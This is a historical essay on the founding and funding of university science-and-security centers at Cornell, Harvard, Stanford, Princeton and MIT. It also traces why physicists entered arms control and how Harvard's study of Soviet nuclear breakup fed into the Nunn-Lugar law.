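# University science-and-security centers and the training of technical arms control experts

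## What the university science-and-security centers were and how they began

A science-and-security center is a university unit where natural and social scientists jointly research and teach weapons and security policy. Cornell, Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each started one between 1970 and 1976, and all five still exist under later names. Their main subject was nuclear weapons. The founders wanted to produce analysis that officials and citizens could use. They also wanted to train hybrid experts, who could do original technical analysis, such as working out how much plutonium a reactor has made, and also work on policy.

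The nuclear arsenals they studied have shrunk from about 60,000 weapons at the end of the Cold War to a little over 12,000 now, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA’s Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years*, but the number of states that own nuclear weapons has risen to nine.

### The terms of the field

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, their testing or their deployment, while disarmament means eliminating a class of weapons. A person can support arms control without wanting disarmament, and the limits that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s still let each side accumulate thousands of warheads. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg described the range of opinion in his introduction to Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, which covers 1976–77. Some people thought weapons were evil in themselves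 and accepted limits as a compromise on the way to disarmament. Others hoped for a global law of nations. A third group treated arms control as a branch of military policy, believing that a verifiable agreement is cheaper and more reliable than an arms race. Lederberg wrote that the numerical limits from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks had at best shifted the competition toward better weapons, and at worst had also set a minimum as well as a maximum size for the two arsenals.

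Nonproliferation means preventing more states or groups from acquiring nuclear weapons. Its main legal instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which most of the world's states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and five recognized nuclear powers accept an obligation to disarm. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons and are not parties to the treaty. Much of the technical work concerns fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires. Plutonium forms in the fuel of ordinary reactors and can be chemically separated from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. Reprocessing can therefore turn a civilian power program into a source of bomb material.

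Missile defense covers systems meant to destroy ballistic missiles or their warheads in flight. It can undermine strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. If one country could destroy most of its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack and then shoot down the few fired back, the enemy would have reason to fire early or to build many more missiles. On this reasoning, even a defense that worked badly could be dangerous, because the other side has to plan for the chance that it works well. In the 1980s, physicists at Cornell argued that President Reagan's missile defense plan was infeasible but still destabilizing. Strategic stability became the arms controllers' usual standard, though the historian Benjamin Wilson has since criticized the concept itself.

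A security clearance is a government's permission for a person to see classified information, usually granted after a background investigation. A scientist with a clearance can read weapon designs and test results when advising the government, but cannot publish them or use them in a public argument. Scientists without clearances have to rely on open-source analysis, the technical study of weapons programs from public information. Anyone can check their work, but they may be missing a fact that an insider knows.

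### Technical advice before the centers

Until the 1970s, nearly all expert advice on nuclear weapons came from people inside the government or invited by it. The weapons laboratories had the deepest knowledge. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist and a leader of the wartime bomb project, continued to consult for the laboratory at Los Alamos while arguing for arms control in magazines. The RAND Corporation, which began in 1946 as a project of the Army Air Forces, employed analysts such as Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, who moved between it and the universities. JASON, which began in 1960, was a group of mostly physicists who spent their summers on the government's technical problems. One of its projects was an electronic barrier to detect troops moving from North to South Vietnam. The President's Science Advisory Committee was the highest-level group, and its members briefed the White House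 directly.

These advisers had other jobs, and most had learned about weapons during or soon after the Second World War. Younger physicists had no ordinary academic path to join them. The advisers also depended on official goodwill. Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist, had served on the president's committee under Eisenhower and had been an assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In the late 1960s he was in line to run the National Science Foundation, but President Nixon rejected the nomination after learning that Long opposed missile defense.

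### The worry about successors

Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, belonged to this older group. He had helped create the Pugwash conferences, an unofficial channel between Soviet and Western scientists, according to Harvard Kennedy School, and he already knew the Ford Foundation well. From 1963 the foundation paid for a committee he chaired, which brought American and Soviet scientists together to discuss arms control. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, the archival guide to the committee's papers, records a first joint meeting in June 1964, held off the record, on international tension, proliferation and anti-missile systems. The last joint meeting took place in Moscow in August 1975.

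McGeorge Bundy, the foundation's president from 1966 to 1979, had been a Harvard dean and then President Kennedy's national security adviser. Steven Miller, a longtime member of Harvard's center who compiled an account of its founding, reports that Doty and Bundy were worried because the wartime generation of arms control experts was growing old and they saw no one to replace it. They thought arms control would stall without specialists. According to a Harvard legend that Miller likes but does not vouch for, the two men sketched their solution on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen, Colorado.

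Some universities were teaching arms control by 1970, although the Belfer Center's *Our History*, the Harvard center's own account, says Doty had noticed that universities were not offering courses on arms control and international security. MIT had graduate seminars on arms control from 1960, according to the MIT Center for International Studies. At Stanford, the political scientist John Lewis, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and the law professor John Barton met around the Vietnam teach-ins and began teaching "Arms Control and Disarmament" in 1970. Long started Cornell's Peace Studies Program the same year. Universities seem to have lacked paid places where a young scientist could spend a few years learning the subject full time. Consistent with this, Harvard first used its Ford money to support eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in 1973–74, and a year later it had 21 fellows and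 a directing staff of four.

### The Ford Foundation's grants

In March 1973 the Ford Foundation's board, advised by a panel of consultants that Bundy had convened, set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Ford had previously made grants to individual scholars such as Henry Kissinger, according to a later Harvard Crimson article on the center, but now it paid for whole research groups. The foundation did not wait for applications, and Bundy, who made the program a personal priority, bypassed its normal procedures. This sped up the program, but it also meant that about $3 million, two-thirds of the total, went to Harvard, where Bundy had been dean.

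Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva also received grants. If all these grants came from the one appropriation, roughly $1.1 million was left for MIT, Geneva and any later recipient.

Sources disagree on whether Stanford was among the first recipients. Carl Kaysen, a former MIT professor and government adviser, remembered Stanford, Cornell and MIT getting similar grants at about the same time as Harvard, but Ford's annual report for 1973 lists first grants only to Harvard, Cornell, MIT and Geneva. According to the history published by CISAC, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Ford gave Stanford money in 1973 to develop a course and a textbook, and a year later gave it a five-year grant for training, research and outreach. Stanford's third interim report covers March 1976 to February 1977, so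 the first year of the grant probably began in March 1974. The accounts can be reconciled if Stanford received a small teaching grant in 1973 and the institutional money in 1974, which is the most likely sequence.

The foundation then tried to make the new groups permanent. In 1977 it promised Harvard another $4 million to turn Doty's program into the Center for Science and International Affairs, the first research center of the Kennedy School of Government, Harvard's school of public policy. The program had relied on short-term grants, but the new money was an endowment, which a university invests so that it can spend the income. In The Harvard Crimson's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, Ira Jackson, an associate dean, said the staff would no longer have to take on "job shop" studies for the government or depend on outside grants from year to year. Doty told The Harvard Crimson that the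 center should train people to deal with international issues in their professional lives.

The Ford Foundation gave endowment funds to four university centers in 1978, including Stanford's. Stanford had to match the money, which took until 1983, and its center was formally established only then. Cornell also accepted an endowment, on conditions that later caused trouble.

### Princeton and the five programs compared

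Princeton's program began in the School of Engineering and Applied Science, which opened a Center for Energy and Environmental Studies in 1971. The university recruited Robert Socolow, a young physicist from Yale, to build the center's research. In 1974 Frank von Hippel, a particle theorist, joined an American Physical Society study of nuclear power reactor safety. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A Scientist in the Public Square* quotes him as saying that the study "made me look like an expert." Within months he had a one-year research post at Princeton.

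There von Hippel worked with Harold Feiveson, a physicist who had helped with the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the State Department. India tested its first nuclear device in May of that year, 1974, which made the connection between reactors and bombs hard to ignore. Mian and Von Hippel (2023), in *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons*, date the program to 1974, while The Daily Princetonian (2006) gives 1975. A collaboration between two researchers has no exact starting date, and the year matters less than the program's origin in energy research. The centers that Ford paid for grew out of the superpower arms race, whereas Princeton's founders came to the subject through reactors and their fuel. The program stayed in the engineering school until 2001, when it moved to the university's school of public affairs.

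| Program today | Founding date | Founders' disciplines | First major funder | Place in the university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell: Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies | 1970 | Chemistry | Ford, from 1973 | Interdisciplinary program, now under the Einaudi Center for International Studies |
| Harvard: Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs | 1973 | Biochemistry | Ford | Faculty program, then the Kennedy School from 1978 |
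| Stanford: Center for International Security and Cooperation | Course 1970; five-year program 1974; center 1983 | Political science, physics, law | Ford | Interdisciplinary center, now in the Freeman Spogli Institute |
| Princeton: Program on Science and Global Security | 1974 | Physics | None of Ford's 1973 money; MacArthur from 2001 | Engineering school, then the public affairs school from 2001 |
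| MIT: Security Studies Program | 1976 | Electrical engineering, chemistry | Ford | Center for International Studies |

The centers are known for their physicists, but chemists did more to start three of the five. The founders came from the old advisory system and built the centers with private money. Doty and Long had both advised Eisenhower's administration. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *History*, its first director, Jack Ruina, had headed the Pentagon's advanced research agency, been president of the Institute for Defense Analyses and served as the MIT vice president responsible for the university's defense laboratories.

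### Four phases of funding, and the position in 2026

Money for university research on peace and security has come in roughly four phases since 1945, with some overlap. Secret government funding was prominent into the 1960s, and most of it went to Princeton and Yale. Private foundations took the lead in the 1970s and 1980s: Ford, the Carnegie Corporation and, from 1984, the MacArthur Foundation, which gave out $133 million in the first seven years of its peace and security program. After the Cold War most of the large foundations lost interest, and Ford turned to domestic social justice and education. The attacks of September 11, 2001 and the wars that followed brought money back from a mixture of sources. The Pentagon's Minerva program paid for social science from 2008, usually at $15 million to $20 million a year. MacArthur spent $100 million on nuclear risks between 2015 and 2020. The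 foundations of Charles and David Koch, libertarian industrialists who blamed war for the growth of government, gave university security centers about $25 million between 2015 and 2019. Federal funding collapsed in 2025, when the Trump administration ended Minerva, cut grants for language and area studies, and dismissed most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace. The science-and-security centers were probably less exposed to these cuts than many others in the field, because so much of their support was private.

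The centers have kept working since. The Belfer Center held more than 60 events on nuclear security and strategic stability in 2025, and in September 2026 the parent center of MIT's program marked its 75th year, which MIT News covered in *Understanding the world, from the Cold War to the age of AI* (2026). Several of the centers are losing their military students. Harvard Magazine's *U.S. Military to Sever Some Academic Ties with Harvard, Hegseth Says* reported that on February 6, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended graduate-level military education, fellowships and certificate programs at Harvard, starting with the 2026–27 academic year. Officers already enrolled could finish. One Kennedy School program for officers had 12 participants in 2026, according to Duke Law.

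A second order, on February 27, extended the ban to MIT, Princeton and other universities. According to *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell* (2026), the order was meant to bring officers' education into line with "the warrior ethos." Hegseth accused the universities of "woke indoctrination." The Tech's *Pentagon to cut senior officer fellowship programs at MIT, other top schools* (2026) reports 21 canceled fellowships at Harvard, seven at MIT and one at Princeton. The order did not affect the centers' research grants, but officers had been part of MIT's program since the 1990s, sitting in on seminars and helping to plan students' visits to military bases. Fortune (2026) listed Liberty, George Mason and Pepperdine among the possible replacements. By August the Pentagon had chosen two public universities, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Virginia Tech, to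 host a military education program, according to The College Fix's *Department of War taps Virginia Tech, UNC Chapel Hill* (2026).

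## Why physicists joined: the bomb, Vietnam and changes of career

Guilt about the atomic bomb is a common explanation for why physicists took up arms control. The best-known evidence for it is a 1947 line by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, who wrote that "the physicists have known sin." *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history of the scientists' postwar political movement, quotes both the line and his 1965 explanation that he had meant the sin of pride, because the scientists had thought they knew what was good for humanity. Time's *Expiation* reported that Oppenheimer had "frankly admitted" science's sense of guilt, but in the passage it quoted, his own words were "a legacy of concern" and a "troubled sense of responsibility."

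Nobody seems to have surveyed arms control scientists about their motives. The evidence comes from what they wrote at the time and from interviews decades later, when their accounts had probably become tidier. One way to check whether guilt over building the bomb drew physicists into the field is to compare the people who built it with those who joined during the Vietnam War and in the 1980s, since many of the later recruits were children in 1945 or not yet born.

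### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote a secret report for the War Department on the political consequences of the bomb. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany after the Nazis took power, chaired the group. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government not to use the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. They wanted it to demonstrate the weapon in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the wartime allies. The United States might then use the bomb on Japan if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. They sought an agreement on international control, which inspectors could enforce by rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined.

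The committee's reasons were mostly strategic. The basic physics was common knowledge, so secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years. The members guessed that other countries might need three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Nuclear weapons favored the attacker, and without an agreement the only protection the members saw was to scatter American industry and city populations across the country. A surprise attack on Japan would also make other governments distrust any later American proposal to ban the weapon. The committee even wrote that if international control looked unlikely, the United States might do better to delay any demonstration and lengthen its lead in the arms race, which suggests that the members were not acting purely out of remorse.

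The committee finished its report on June 11, eight weeks before Hiroshima, so guilt over the bombing cannot explain it. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) says doubts surfaced in Chicago because scientists there had more time to think than their colleagues at Los Alamos. The Chicago laboratory's main task had been to prove that a chain reaction and plutonium production would work, and the main work had since moved elsewhere.

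Franck had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War, and his friend Niels Bohr had criticized him for it. Franck's grandson Frank von Hippel tells the story in *Citizen Scientist*, a long published interview (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021). When Franck joined the bomb project in 1942, he set the condition that the highest levels of government would hear his views if the United States was ever in a position to use nuclear weapons first. Von Hippel thinks the gas work may have made his grandfather more careful.

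The government considered the proposal. Four senior project scientists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

### The federation and the Pugwash conferences

For two months after Hiroshima the project's scientists kept fairly quiet, as the War Department had asked. On October 3, 1945, the department released the May-Johnson bill on atomic energy. Many scientists read it as giving the military permanent control of their field and extending wartime secrecy into peacetime. By October 31 people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. The bill failed, and a law establishing civilian control replaced it in August 1946.

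The Federation of American Scientists says its founders believed they had a duty, as experts and citizens, to educate the public about the dangers of the atomic age. They also wanted international cooperation on nuclear energy. But they organized in response to a threat to their own working conditions, and a physicist could oppose military secrecy without regretting the bomb.

An encyclopedia entry, *Federation of American Scientists*, puts the wider movement at roughly 3,000 scientists and estimates that about 90 percent of Manhattan Project scientists supported the federation's mission. People could support that mission for many reasons, so these figures don't show why scientists joined. Drueding found that the movement consisted mainly of young, rank-and-file scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older. Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Fermi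 and Compton took no part. Atomic Archive notes that Lawrence, Fermi and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer had found the May-Johnson bill acceptable. The men with the largest personal share in the bomb therefore did the least in the movement, but they already had influence with the government, and their absence does not prove that they felt no guilt.

The Pugwash conferences grew out of alarm over the hydrogen bomb. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a warning about nuclear war that Albert Einstein had signed days before his death, and this led directly to a meeting in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). Russell believed that scientists had a special duty to speak because they had helped to unleash the danger and because their training had taught them detachment, reasons that Nickerson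 (2013), in *Taking a Stand*, found in his letters and speeches. Russell wanted the meeting to be independent because official delegates could not speak freely, and he especially wanted communists and anti-communists in the same room.

The organizers sent 64 invitations, but only 30 people accepted and 22 came, 14 of them physicists. Joseph Rotblat, one of the organizers, had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb program. He recalled that many of those who refused had other engagements, some suspected political bias, and only a small minority thought that scientists should not meddle in such matters. Those who came included Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch, both from Franck's committee, and Paul Doty, who later started Harvard's center.

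### Hans Bethe, adviser and critic

Bethe's career is also hard to explain by guilt. He led the theory group at Los Alamos during the war. In January 1950 President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and in April Bethe published strategic and moral arguments against it. He nevertheless spent his summers at Los Alamos helping to develop it because, in von Hippel's account, he wanted to be on the inside.

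Von Hippel was a young researcher at Cornell from 1964 to 1966, and he remembers Bethe then as a government adviser who did not criticize policy in public. In 1967, after President Johnson decided to deploy a missile defense system against the advice of his own science advisers, Bethe joined Richard Garwin, another physicist who advised the government, in openly attacking the plan. Their 1968 article in *Scientific American* drew many younger physicists into the debate. Bethe's career shows that one person could help a weapons laboratory and also argue for limits, though he seems to have mostly alternated between the two. He seems to have been guided each time less by remorse than by where he thought he would have more influence.

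### Vietnam and the students

Von Hippel, later a founder of Princeton's program, was seven when the United States bombed Hiroshima. He had a family connection to the bomb through his grandfather, Franck, and Hand reports in *Worriers and Optimists* that he is prouder of the Franck Report than of his grandfather's achievements in physics. But Franck never talked to him about the Manhattan Project itself, and the connection did not make him an activist. He was "completely oblivious" to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when he was settling into his first research job, in Chicago.

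He assumed that a physicist had to become famous, as Bohr and Franck had, before anyone would listen to him about nuclear weapons. It was becoming clear that he would not be famous. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly that perhaps one in a thousand physicists made important contributions to particle theory, and that he "wasn't going to be that one person." He changed careers partly because he thought the field would progress just as well without him.

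Von Hippel was drawn into the field while teaching physics at Stanford from 1966 to 1969. Students who faced the draft occupied a campus laboratory that did classified research for the Army. The other assistant professors had elected him to the new Faculty Senate without asking him, which brought him into the debate, and the senate voted to end secret research on campus. A graduate student, Joel Primack, asked the physicist Sidney Drell, one of President Nixon's science advisers, why the president's policy was so bad if the advice was good. Drell replied that he could not say what the advice was because it was secret.

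Primack set up a student workshop to find out why the advisory system was not working, and von Hippel became its faculty adviser in 1970. Their study concluded that officials sometimes used secret scientific advice to make political decisions look respectable. While turning the study into a book, they came across scientists who had just finished their doctorates, worked for groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, and influenced policy by taking their analyses to the press. The war had given von Hippel a reason to distrust official policy, and he says the example of these scientists finally taught him that he did not need to be famous to influence it.

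Several other physicists from Stanford made similar moves, including Ernest Moniz, later Secretary of Energy, and John Holdren, later President Obama's science adviser. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel denied that he had influenced them, although he had taught some of them. He credited the Vietnam War, which he said made them question how to spend their lives. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Frank von Hippel* (2023), he said that discontent over Vietnam had amplified an interest in nuclear weapons he already had from his grandfather.

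The war also brought together the founders of Stanford's arms control course. John Lewis told the story in a speech at an anniversary party, which CISAC (2009) transcribed. Wolfgang Panofsky had invited him to the university's accelerator laboratory, where he spoke about Vietnam on the lawn to several hundred employees. Afterwards Panofsky said that they ought to teach the students in a proper course, and mentioned that John Barton was already teaching something related. Thousands of students were then learning about the war at teach-ins, and Lewis thought they needed serious courses too. Anger over a conventional war led to a course on nuclear weapons most likely because physicists knew something about nuclear weapons that other critics of the government did not.

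### The recruits of the 1980s

By 1987 a physicist who wanted to change careers could apply for a science fellowship at Stanford's center. Benoit Morel, a 38-year-old French-Swiss particle theorist, had accepted one while he considered his future, and he decided not to return to Europe to continue his theoretical work. In *How to Study Arms Control*, Spangenburg described this career shift as typical of about half of the center's science fellows.

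That journalist's estimate is the closest thing to a statistic on how people entered the field, but it covers their careers, not their reasons for changing them. Morel was born several years after Hiroshima and came from the same overcrowded specialty as von Hippel, so similar doubts about his prospects may have motivated him. Drell, by then the center's co-director, said the program's purpose was to "restock the talent pool of scientists" who could serve as critics or consultants.

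Other recruits had more political reasons. During the debate over President Reagan's missile defense plan, when some physicists were organizing a boycott of missile defense research, several graduate students at Cornell gave up physics for nuclear weapons policy. Von Hippel names four of them, Dan Fenstermacher, Lisbeth Gronlund, Edwin Lyman and David Wright, and thinks Bethe's example probably encouraged them. He also told the Wilson Center that the people who came to Princeton were usually activists, while most at Harvard and Stanford wanted academic careers or government jobs. This is only his impression, and he helped run one of the three programs, but it suggests that motives varied by center as well as by generation.

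Some people came because a friend asked them. Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had as much reason for guilt as anyone in the field. At the Stanford anniversary, he recalled that after he retired, William Perry, whom he knew from defense committees, called to ask what he was doing. "This and that," May answered, and Perry said he might as well do it at Stanford. May may also have had deeper reasons that he chose not to share at an anniversary party.

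### Responsibility for building and responsibility for knowing

Franck and his colleagues had given two reasons for speaking up. The first was that they had helped build the bomb. They wrote that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for the use of their discoveries, because this one was so much more dangerous than earlier inventions. The second was that they understood the danger. They described themselves as a few citizens "cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of humanity was unaware, and said that their acquaintance with the science obliged them to offer advice. In June 1945 hardly anyone could have told these two kinds of responsibility apart, since almost the only people who understood the bomb were those who were building it.

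After Hiroshima, the government published an account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. In the closing chapter, *General Summary* (Nuclear Weapon Archive), Smyth wrote that he hoped scientists around the country would use the report to help their fellow citizens decide what to do. Most of those scientists had never worked on a bomb, but Smyth wanted their help because they could understand the physics and explain it.

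Some people tried to extend the weapon builders' responsibility to people who had not worked on the weapons. The German physicist Max Born wrote to Russell in 1955 that he had never taken an active part in nuclear physics but felt "responsible for what physics has collectively done." A physicist of Born's generation could sincerely feel this way about his profession, but it is harder to see why a student born in 1960 should. This sense of responsibility also gives a political scientist no reason to join.

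People who help build a technology do not always want to limit it. The chemist Glenn Seaborg developed the method for separating plutonium, with Franck as his nominal supervisor, and served on Franck's committee. As chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, he promoted plutonium as the fuel of the future. Von Hippel, Franck's grandson, had no part in inventing the process but has spent decades trying to end its use. He told a young relative that he was trying to stop something his grandfather had helped to start.

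Knowledge can be taught, so the responsibility that comes with it can be passed on. A physicist born after the war can learn how a reactor makes plutonium or how a missile warhead might evade a defense, and will then notice when an official claim is wrong. This kind of responsibility leaves open what the expert should recommend, and equally well-informed physicists disagreed about the hydrogen bomb and missile defense. But only this kind could have answered Doty and Bundy's worry about successors. Young scientists had not helped build the bomb, but a fellowship could pay them for a few years while they learned enough to be useful.

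## Harvard: a center that supplied officials as well as reports

Harvard's center had more money than the others to spend on such fellowships. Steven Miller counted more than 400 research fellows over its first quarter-century, or about 16 new ones a year. Miller himself arrived as a postdoctoral fellow in 1977 and was still there nearly 50 years later, according to Harvard Kennedy School. He also edited *International Security*, the quarterly journal that Doty founded in 1975.

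Doty had started the program in Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. With the Ford endowment, it moved to the Kennedy School, which prepared students for public office and had many former officials among its professors. Graham Allison, the incoming dean, told The Harvard Crimson that he hoped the center would be a "hub" for public policy work across the university. It became the Robert and Renée Belfer Center in 1996–97, when gifts from the Belfer family gave it a second endowment. The center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997* ranks this as the fourth major step in its history. Even with an endowment, the center still needed short-term grants for its larger projects. The Carnegie Corporation paid for its 1991 study of the Soviet arsenal, and the MacArthur Foundation supported its later work on nuclear materials.

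Doty brought in people with government experience, and Allison continued the practice. Harvard scholars also went into government. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, ran nuclear proliferation policy for Jimmy Carter's administration in the late 1970s and often consulted Doty and another colleague, Albert Carnesale. In the 1980s Nye, Carnesale and Allison led a project on avoiding nuclear war and edited *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), a book on how such a war might start. In 2025, shortly before he died, Nye said that "the clearest way of carrying an idea into a government is inside a skull." He had come to think that the most important thing the three had done was to train younger scholars who later worked on nuclear issues in government.

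### The study of a nuclear state breaking up

In 1991 the Soviet Union, which had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, was breaking up. No nuclear-armed state had broken up before. Ashton Carter, a theoretical physicist who then directed the center, led a group that studied what might happen to the weapons. His co-authors were Miller, Charles Zraket and Kurt Campbell, who later became deputy secretary of state.

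Most earlier work on nuclear danger had dealt with the weapons themselves, such as whether one side's missiles could destroy the other's in a first strike. Carter's group asked who had custody of the warheads and what would stop anyone else from taking them. He had worked on nuclear command and control in his first Pentagon job, about a decade earlier. In his 2016 *Remarks at the 25th Anniversary of the Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Department of Defense), he described command and control as "a human, social system" as well as a technical one. Locks and codes offer limited protection if the guards stop obeying orders or the government that pays them disappears.

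*Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) described how Soviet control of nuclear weapons might break down through political revolution, the secession of republics or widespread civil disorder. Weapons, fissile material or the knowledge to make a bomb could then fall into dangerous hands. The paper recommended that the United States immediately start paying to help the Soviet Union, and whatever states replaced it, secure and dismantle the weapons. Arms control had until then mostly meant negotiating limits with an adversary, but this proposal called for the two adversaries to work together on a danger to both.

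The group concluded that there was "no option to wait, deliberate or negotiate at length," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*. Carter told the newspaper that some 15,000 weapons across Russia and three other republics needed dismantling and that the Soviets could manage about 2,000 a year without technical help, so the job would take more than seven years. The newspaper called the work a six-month study and reported its release on November 21, so the group had probably started around May, before the August coup attempt against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, made the problem obvious to others.

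### What Congress was already doing

Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had worried about the security of nuclear weapons for years. In a 1995 speech, he traced his concern to a 1975 tour of American nuclear sites in Germany. His hosts assured him that everything was safe, but a guard handed him a note inviting him to the barracks, where he heard that some of the guards were on drugs. Later he asked the general in charge of America's strategic bombers and missiles whether each superpower could tell who had fired a single missile at it. After six months' work, the general's staff reported that the United States was fair at this and the Soviet Union much worse. Nunn concluded that the United States would be safer if the Soviets got better at it, because they might otherwise blame America for someone else's attack, and the same reasoning supports paying to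 protect Soviet warheads.

Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow a few days after the coup failed. He kept asking who had controlled the nuclear weapons while Gorbachev was captive, and got evasive answers. By then there was also public discussion of the subject. In *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, a September paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1991) accepted that concern about control of the weapons was legitimate but complained that Western leaders were using it to justify support for a central Soviet authority.

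Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wanted to send humanitarian aid. He and Nunn combined their proposals in an amendment to the annual defense bill, which would have paid for food, medicine, and technical help to transport, store and dismantle nuclear and chemical weapons. The central idea of the later law was therefore already in a bill before Carter briefed the senators in November. But Carter and Nunn had often met at events sponsored by Carnegie, so they may have shared some of these ideas earlier.

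The amendment failed. Neither chamber had included it in its own version of the bill, and many members did not want to send money to the Soviets when poor Americans needed help. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it around November 13. Nunn later remembered withdrawing it in late September, but the November Los Angeles Times report confirms the later date.

Soviet officials and analysts were also making the case in Washington. In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a collection of participants' recollections and later research, Soskis (2013) lists four visitors who asked for American help between late October and mid-November. One of them, Deputy Minister of Atomic Energy Viktor Mikhailov, told a group of senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its weapons.

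### The briefings and the law

On November 19 David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought Carter together with Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also attended. Carter presented the study and stayed after the meeting with three Senate aides to draft the legislation.

Two days later Nunn and Lugar invited about 16 senators from both parties to breakfast, and Carter repeated his briefing. His assistant at Harvard, Laura Holgate, had managed the study and flown down with the analysis the night before. Nobody thought to send Carter out when he finished, so he stayed and watched the senators bargain over their support. Nunn told him afterwards never to tell anyone what he had seen.

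The Senate passed the measure by 86 votes to 8, most likely on November 25. Carter and Perry's memoir gives November 28, but that was Thanksgiving. President George H. W. Bush signed it on December 12. The Senate had approved up to $500 million, but the final law let the Pentagon move $400 million from its existing budget to secure and destroy Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons. The program's official name became Cooperative Threat Reduction, though most people call it Nunn-Lugar.

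Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect" and that he and Lugar had never seen opinion in the Senate change so abruptly. The Senate voted on the second amendment about twelve days after the first was withdrawn. But the amendment had also changed in that time. It had gained a leading Republican sponsor, it no longer covered the transport of emergency food, and its sponsors presented it as national security rather than foreign aid. Nunn recalled that the first version never came to a vote because opposition on the floor was so strong, although some accounts say the briefing led senators to switch their votes.

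The people closest to the drafting made fairly modest claims for the study. Carter and Perry wrote that Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already working on a similar plan. Richard Combs, one of the aides, said the study had "reinforced" Nunn's conviction. A former Harvard staff member told a later researcher that Carter had not gone to the meeting to promote any particular program. The staff member also thought that Congress might have lacked the content for a bill without the project's findings, and that Harvard could never have turned its ideas into law without the senators.

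Soskis judges that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. The primary accounts support this. The study gave Nunn detailed evidence for what he already believed and helped win over colleagues who had resisted him two weeks earlier. The speed mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved within two weeks of Bush's signature.

### Ashton Carter's route to the Pentagon

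The money was slow to start moving. The White House had been lukewarm, and *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, a July 1992 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that most of the $400 million had not been assigned to specific projects. Nunn gave three reasons for the delay: administrations rarely give priority to ideas from Congress, the Pentagon had to cut other programs to find the money, and the new governments in the former Soviet republics struggled to make hard decisions.

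In March 1992 Carter and Perry traveled with the two senators to Russia and Ukraine on a trip that Carnegie helped pay for. The next year Aspin became President Clinton's first secretary of defense. Perry became deputy secretary and then secretary, and Carter took leave from Harvard to become an assistant secretary, responsible for making the program work. Holgate later ran it as a deputy assistant secretary. Carter moved between Harvard and Washington for the rest of his career. He served as President Obama's secretary of defense from 2015 to 2017, then returned to lead the Belfer Center until his death in 2022.

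The center was only one part of this route. Carter already had Pentagon experience when he led the study, and Carnegie's meetings had introduced him to the senators. Harvard gave him colleagues from other disciplines, an assistant and enough time to prepare an answer before officials urgently needed one. He got the chance to put it into practice because a new president took office 14 months after the briefing.

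Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up all the nuclear warheads on their territory within three years of agreeing to do so, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2012), an organization Nunn helped found. A CIA list from September 1991, declassified in 2016, showed 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary when the law passed, had pointed out that the Soviets could lose as many as 250 weapons even if they kept control of 99 percent of their whole stockpile. Blanton and Savranskaya (2016), in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked*, report that no weapons leaked and give the program much of the credit.

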